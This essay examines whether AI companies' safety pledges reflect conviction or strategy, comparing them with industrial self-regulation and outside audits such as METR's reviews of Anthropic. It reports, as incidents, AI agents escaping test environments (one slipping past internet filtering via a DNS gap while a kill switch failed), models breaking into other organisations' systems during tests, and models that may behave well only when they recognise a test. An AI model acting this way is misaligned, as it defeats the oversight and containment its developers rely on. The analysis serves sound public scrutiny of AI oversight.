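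Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but chose to rewrite the policy openly instead. This counts slightly in its favour, since a company concerned only with appearances might have preferred the quieter method. The quieter method was risky, though, because outsiders read these policies line by line. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the safeguards it built but writes that it is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

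The rewrite is a poor test of how Anthropic behaves under pressure. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would stop while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected the disadvantages of keeping it to become too great, and nobody knows what it would have done if that had happened. Changing a promise early is both more honest and less embarrassing than breaking it later.

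Under the toy model, it is useful to look at what the company kept. Anthropic kept the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons, which it had introduced in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. It also added reports on its models' risks every three to six months, some with outside review. These measures may well prevent harm, but they are also affordable and visible, so a strategic company would have made the same choices.

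### Computing power that never arrived

OpenAI's best-known broken promise had more to do with money than with rivals' conduct. In July 2023 it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

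Computing power was scarce, and whatever the team used was unavailable for products. But OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so the promise became easier to keep as the company grew. If its capacity tripled every year, that amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. Abandoning a commitment that is getting easier to keep reflects worse on a company than abandoning one that is getting harder. OpenAI could argue that its four-year promise runs until July 2027 and that other teams do similar research, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check.

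### When OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI has also accepted some delay for safety. Axios reported that on August 18, 2026, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause came after one of its agents, a model that acts on its own, escaped from a test environment in July.

The next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent working on an information-retrieval task got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).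 Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with the internet blocked.

The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), gives some idea of what OpenAI lost by pausing the training of its frontier models. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running, so the company lost no sales directly. It did lose the affected training run, which it decided to restart from the beginning with more safety training instead of resuming. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the one in August covered only part of the company's training. OpenAI has not said how much money either pause cost or how much it delayed products.

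There is no good evidence that rivals gained from the pauses. Google and others could have used the time, but 11 days is short compared with the months needed to develop a model, and other events affect each company's progress. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, was also slowing down. After its own models broke out of test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and stopped non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported him.

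The September pause is some evidence of conviction, because OpenAI described the incident as less serious than earlier ones and, as far as is publicly known, no law required it to stop. But OpenAI also had strategic reasons to stop. Another escape could have brought lawsuits or new rules, and the company announced the pause on September 25, four days before its executives were due at the White House to sign the accord on AI safety. A longer pause, while rivals continued and nobody was watching, would be much stronger evidence of conviction.

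Outsiders also see little of what happens before a release. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that employees fear models inside their companies are unsafe to release. Employees know more than outsiders, so their fears deserve some weight. But a company that withholds an unsafe model is doing what a safety commitment requires. The fears would become evidence of a strategic motive if the company released the model without fixing the problem because a rival had released something similar.

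### The argument for staying competitive

A sincere company might have good reasons to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic's version of the argument appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it seems to need five premises:

1. Other developers will build dangerous systems whether or not this company does.
2. They will not slow down much if this company stops.
3. The company is more careful than the developers who would take its place.
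4. It can reduce the danger only if it stays near the front, because safety research needs the best models and governments listen to the leaders.
5. By staying in the race, it does not make the race so much faster that it cancels these benefits.

If all five premises are true, a company that stops alone makes the world more dangerous. In the toy model, the harm that the pause prevents, H, is then negative, which reverses the usual prediction. Suppose a company would lose 6 by pausing, and would gain a reward of 10 if outsiders noticed, which is 90% likely. Suppose also that the pause would add 4 of harm. A strategic company pauses, because the expected reward of 9 is more than 6. A sincere company also subtracts the added harm, which leaves only 5, so it does not pause. Under these premises, the company that keeps a famous promise longest could be the one that cares least about harm.

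The first premise is plausible, since several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI. The claim that rivals would never slow down is less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back their training in the late summer of 2026, although each had suffered incidents of its own and may not have been responding to the other. A company that refuses to slow down because it assumes its rivals won't reciprocate also can't learn whether they would.

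Any company can claim to be more careful than the companies that would replace it. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three will keep going. A company can sincerely believe this and still be wrong, because people know their own good intentions but can only guess at other people's.

The claim that safety researchers need their company to stay near the front is partly right. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so researchers who study it need access to them. But they could get access through arrangements such as an agreement with another company, and much safety research works on smaller or older models. A company also loses more the further it falls behind, so the argument justifies avoiding a two-year pause much better than a two-month one.

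Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company stops. If it continues, its research and example lower the danger from others to 7%, while its own models add 1 point, so the total is 8% and it should continue. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, adding 3 points, the total is 11% and it should stop. Nobody has good real figures, so Anthropic's decision rests on a judgement about which well-informed people can honestly disagree.

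### What would distinguish conviction from an excuse

A strategic company that wanted to drop a promise that was hurting its business would make the same argument. It would point to careless rivals and slow governments, and say it regretted the change. The argument is therefore almost no evidence of either motive.

Another difficulty for Anthropic is that it could have made the same argument in 2023. The company had competitors then, and in its footnote it considered their conduct and refused to treat it as an excuse. Anthropic can reply that it expected governments to act before the hardest requirements applied, and they didn't. That would be a good reason to change the policy, but it would be more convincing if the company had written in 2023 that the promise would lapse unless governments acted by a certain date.

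Conditions set in advance are useful because the company chooses them before it knows which choice will be profitable. They have to be more precise than DuPont's "reputable evidence" to work. A company could name the rivals that matter, the abilities that count as dangerous, the longest pause it would accept and an outsider to decide whether the conditions have been met. It could then promise to pause if the named rivals did the same. A sincere company would lose little by making this promise, because its argument for continuing depends on rivals not stopping. A strategic company would be more reluctant, since it might have to keep the promise.

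Under a limited commitment in its 2026 policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The July 2026 version still had a section on such commitments. If Anthropic gains a clear lead and releases the model anyway, it will not be able to justify the release by pointing to careless rivals. However, Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is clear, which weakens the commitment.

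The argument also applies only to safety work that would let a rival get ahead. A sincere company that dropped its promise to pause should therefore still run cheap tests, disclose embarrassing results and lobby for a law that would bind every company. It should lobby harder than before, because such a law would remove the competitive pressure that made it drop the promise. Researchers could check this by comparing the company's lobbying and safety budget in the year before the change with those in the two years after it. If these shrank too, competition would be a poor explanation for the company's retreat unless it was running out of money.

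### Ownership as a shield

Even a sincere chief executive may give way to investors who can replace her with someone more commercial. Founders sometimes prevent this by keeping voting control when they sell shares. Anthropic did so in its stock market filing of October 26, 2026, according to *Fortune* that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven founders' joint company carries 50.1% of the vote, so people who buy the public shares get almost no control.

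The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which they can do without losing that vote. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price. If a safety measure lowered the value of a founder's stake by $100 million, he would personally lose only $20 million. But the other $80 million would come out of his donations, and a founder who believes they save lives may mind that loss just as much.

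Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The trustees, who own no stock, must therefore accept the argument before the company can rely on it. But the company was already required to consult the trust about policy changes in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. The public doesn't know whether the trustees found the argument for that change convincing or were unconvinced but did not prevent it.

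Voting control protects a company's leaders from investor pressure whether or not they care about safety. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so investors could not have forced him to stop Project Mercury or prevented him from continuing it. Voting control also helps outsiders interpret a company's actions, because a founder who has it cannot plausibly blame shareholders when the company cuts safety work.

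This protection also doesn't remove other kinds of pressure. Customers can leave, lenders can refuse to lend, and employees who own shares can go to a competitor. OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal power over the company when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of them with shares to sell, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

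The control that protects Anthropic's founders ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. A sincere founder who expects competition to get worse should want both the founders' control and the trust's power to be hard to undo, even for himself, because he may later be under more pressure and find the arguments for giving way more persuasive.

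## Whether outside checks matter more than motives

A founder's voting control protects good intentions only if the founder has them, but outside checks might make intentions matter much less. In the toy model, frequent enough inspections led even a strategic company to replace the valves at its depot with ones as good as a sincere company's. If checks generally work like this, regulators can spend their money on inspectors instead of trying to guess companies' motives.

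The model assumes that the inspector is honest. Suppose his visits give a company that installs new valves a 70% chance of earning a reward of 10. The expected reward is 7 and the valves cost 6, so a strategic company installs them. Now suppose he passes old valves as new half the time. The company can then expect 3.5 with its old valves, so new ones would earn it only 3.5 more, which is less than they cost, and it keeps the old ones. A sincere company installs new valves in both cases. A poor check therefore makes the two companies act differently again, and it also hides the difference, since both may now have a certificate.

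### Companies that promised to police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied checks and motives together in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, fix them and take steps to prevent a repeat. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel used facilities' later compliance to judge which had kept that promise and which had made it only symbolically.

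Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, which supports the case for outside checks. Surveillance of competitors matters because a careful business can lose customers to a careless one nearby, as with New York's emissions testers. Inspecting every business removes some of that disadvantage.

Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is one of the closest tests of motive so far. A company that signs up under threat gets much of its reward as soon as the threat recedes, as the sponsors of untested chemicals did. A company that signs up without a threat has less of this strategic incentive, so it is more likely to have another reason, such as conviction. The test also avoids circularity, because the evidence of motive comes before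 the conduct it is supposed to predict.

The test is still indirect, because Short and Toffel observed the circumstances in which companies made their promises, not what their managers wanted. Volunteers could expect lower fines and perhaps some goodwill from the regulator, and the Clean Air Act applied to them whether or not they signed.

Threats may produce this result by bringing in reluctant companies or by weakening the motives of willing ones. Imagine 100 plants, of which 30 would sign up unprompted and 21 of those would follow through. A threat brings in 50 more, of which 10 follow through. The share of signers that keep their promise drops from 70% to 39%, but the number rises from 21 to 31, so the threat helped. If the threat also made the original 30 resentful, and only 9 of them followed through, the total would be 19, and the regulator would have done better not to make it. Both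 explanations predict that threatened signers will follow through less often than unthreatened ones, but they call for opposite policies.

Companies with a poor record of obeying the law most needed policing, but they were significantly less likely to follow through on promises to police themselves. They may have lacked conviction, or had old equipment and weak management that a promise could not fix. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can use companies' sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

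### Certified chemical plants

Responsible Care's members had not cut pollution faster than other chemical companies while they assessed themselves. The programme later tried outside checks, starting with a mild form in 1996. People from other companies in the industry could review a member's management, but they did not look for legal violations. In 1998 a campaign group telephoned members' plants to ask for information that the programme required them to share. Only 25% of the plants were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

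From 2005, members had to get a certificate from an independent auditing firm. The first was due by the end of 2007, and members had to renew it every three years. Two groups of economists then compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, counts only improvement beyond that of the other plants over the same years as an effect of certification. If emissions fell by 10% at both sets of plants, the estimated effect would be zero.

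*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average, even with instrumental variables. Li and colleagues studied accidents over the same years at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms and also found an effect indistinguishable from zero.

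The accident result is the weaker of the two because serious accidents are rare. If they were as common as in the earlier study of Responsible Care, the sample's 10,315 yearly records would include only about 115 to 165 of them, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. A real improvement in emissions is easier to find because emissions vary every year at every plant.

Certification may have had little left to add. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a draft of the emissions study, reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so by then plants outside the programme had to do most of the same things. Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had enough reason of their own to prevent accidents.

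If the aim was cleaner air, the auditors were also checking the wrong thing. According to the draft, such certificates require a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they don't require any particular level of emissions. An honest auditor could therefore certify a polluting plant if its paperwork was in order.

Some auditors may also have been too lenient because they depended on the companies for business. Neither study measured this, but an experiment in India shows how much it can matter.

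### The auditors of Gujarat

In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite the example of ISO 14001, the environmental standard on which Responsible Care based its certification. They tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

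An auditor could lose his licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking and analysing all the readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them all. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

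For two years, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system at a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from a separate agency visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

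Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, perhaps because a much lower figure would have looked suspicious without helping the plant any more. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

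Some auditors worked for plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where a client could not dismiss them for a bad report. The improvement therefore came from changes in how auditors behaved, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is the best evidence in this field that an institution can get honest work from people with mixed motives.

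The study does not show which of the four changes was responsible, because the auditors got them all together. A company that copied only the lottery, without the repeat measurements, might improve honesty much less. The regulator's powers were also essential. It could fine or close a plant that broke the limits, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, which were the plants that cleaned up most. A trade association that has never expelled a member can't expect the same response to an honest audit.

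### Two institutions for mixed motives

The American nuclear industry had a stronger reason than the chemical industry to police its members. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any plant could lead the government to close them all. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this situation.

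INPO sends a team of experienced operators and engineers to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, reads their procedures, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The public does not see the grades. INPO's defenders argue that this secrecy helps staff talk more openly, which may be true, but it also means that outsiders have to judge the system mainly by the plants' records.

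Those records improved. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission became stricter over the same period, and owners lose a lot of money on electricity sales when a reactor shuts down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far INPO depended on the commission. INPO criticised the plant's management privately for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the two top executives soon left. Rees attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to the threat of government sanctions. Li and colleagues repeat this point to explain why Responsible Care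 might need some outside pressure.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston checks research rather than conduct. The EPA and the makers of cars and engines set it up in 1980 to study the harm from vehicle exhaust, and each side provides about half of its core funding. Carmakers fear expensive rules based on weak evidence, while the EPA needs evidence that will hold up in court if carmakers sue.

The institute keeps both sponsors from influencing the results. An independent board oversees it. One committee of scientists chooses the projects, and a second committee that had no part in the choice reviews the findings. The institute publishes the findings with the reviewers' comments, even if the findings don't suit the sponsors. By contrast, executives at the tobacco industry's research centre could approve projects without asking the scientists.

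The institute faced its best-known test in the late 1990s. A Harvard study of six American cities had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on it to set a strict new limit. Industry groups attacked the study and demanded the data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which chose a new team to analyse them. Carmakers helped pay for the work, but in 2000 the team reported that the original findings held up.

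In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the short-term effect of particles on deaths in a large study for the institute. Correcting it lowered the estimated rise in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre from 0.41% to 0.27%. The institute published the correction, which the EPA's critics welcomed.

INPO and the institute both get useful work from companies without requiring them to be sincere. INPO relies on the companies' shared fear of disaster, with a regulator in the background. The institute relies on having two sponsors with opposed interests, neither of which has control. However, the institute has no power over what a company does with the findings, and INPO publishes very little.

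### Who reviews the AI companies

AI companies have started to accept outside reviewers, on terms that are still changing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked at the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment.

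Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For this review METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, so it could assess the company's argument but not check most of the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or deleted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The veto is still a weakness, because readers who see only published reviews can't tell whether a company has blocked others. METR could solve this by announcing each review when it begins, much as drug companies now register their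 trials.

Two weeks later, METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could delete only information that was not already public, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had deleted anything and whether any conclusion depended on the deleted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

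METR has no legal power over Anthropic, but its criticism seems to have had some effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published a second version of the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

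Preparing for a review can also expose a problem before the reviewer finds it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Staff noticed the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million records and found no more incidents of similar severity.

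Not everyone accepts METR as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself discloses that it shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, which might require an accountant to decline an audit.

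METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't made it harmless. METR has also traditionally relied on donations and refused fees from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has less to lose from an unfavorable report than Gujarat's auditors did. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But Anthropic could stop cooperating with METR after a report it disliked, while a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

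### The auditors due by December 31

The White House accord of September 2026 included a promise of outside audits but set no dates for them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX) each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

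Under an agreement to "hire an external auditor", the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The agreement also does not specify what the auditor may see or publish.

| Check | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central pool | Plant and regulator |
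| INPO | The industry's own institute | All the operators | Operators and regulator |
| Health Effects Institute | Independent scientists | Government and industry | Everyone |
| METR's October review | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Mainly METR's donors | Everyone, unless Anthropic vetoes it |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Not specified |

The companies also have a strategic reason to make the audits look convincing. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. A company that wants to avoid those rules needs a respectable auditor, whether or not the audit finds any problems.

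Copying the Gujarat system would be difficult, because few organisations can assess an advanced AI model and those that can may have ties to its makers. Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect. But they could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests without warning. A company that offered to accept an auditor it had not chosen, and to let that auditor publish, would give better evidence of sincerity than one that only met the December deadline. The offer would be weaker evidence once the government required it.

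### What nobody thought to measure

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water. The damage had built up over years, while both INPO and the government were inspecting the plant. Many engineers believed acid on such a hot surface would dry into harmless crystals, so few insisted on looking underneath the deposits. This belief was convenient for the owner, who wanted to keep the plant running, but the inspectors' motives were not the problem.

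Checks can make an unmeasured danger worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when someone has several tasks, rewarding the measurable ones may draw effort away from the others. A strategic company with ten safety engineers and an audit of chemical leaks will put most of the engineers on leaks. If a slower hazard that no auditor measures is more dangerous, the audit may have increased the total harm. A sincere company would have the same incentive, since it also wants to pass, but it would have a reason to keep some engineers on the other hazard.

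The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for the filters' first eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a researcher's commentary on the company's own disclosure. An auditor who tested the filters only on ordinary customers' conversations would have found them working and missed the gap.

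AI models are also difficult to audit because they may recognise when they are being tested. A factory manager who knows when the auditor is coming can run the cleaning equipment that day, which is why Gujarat's repeat visits were unannounced. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass even an honest audit by a fully independent auditor.

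Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised, but could not yet say whether those tests would catch the behaviour that people fear most.
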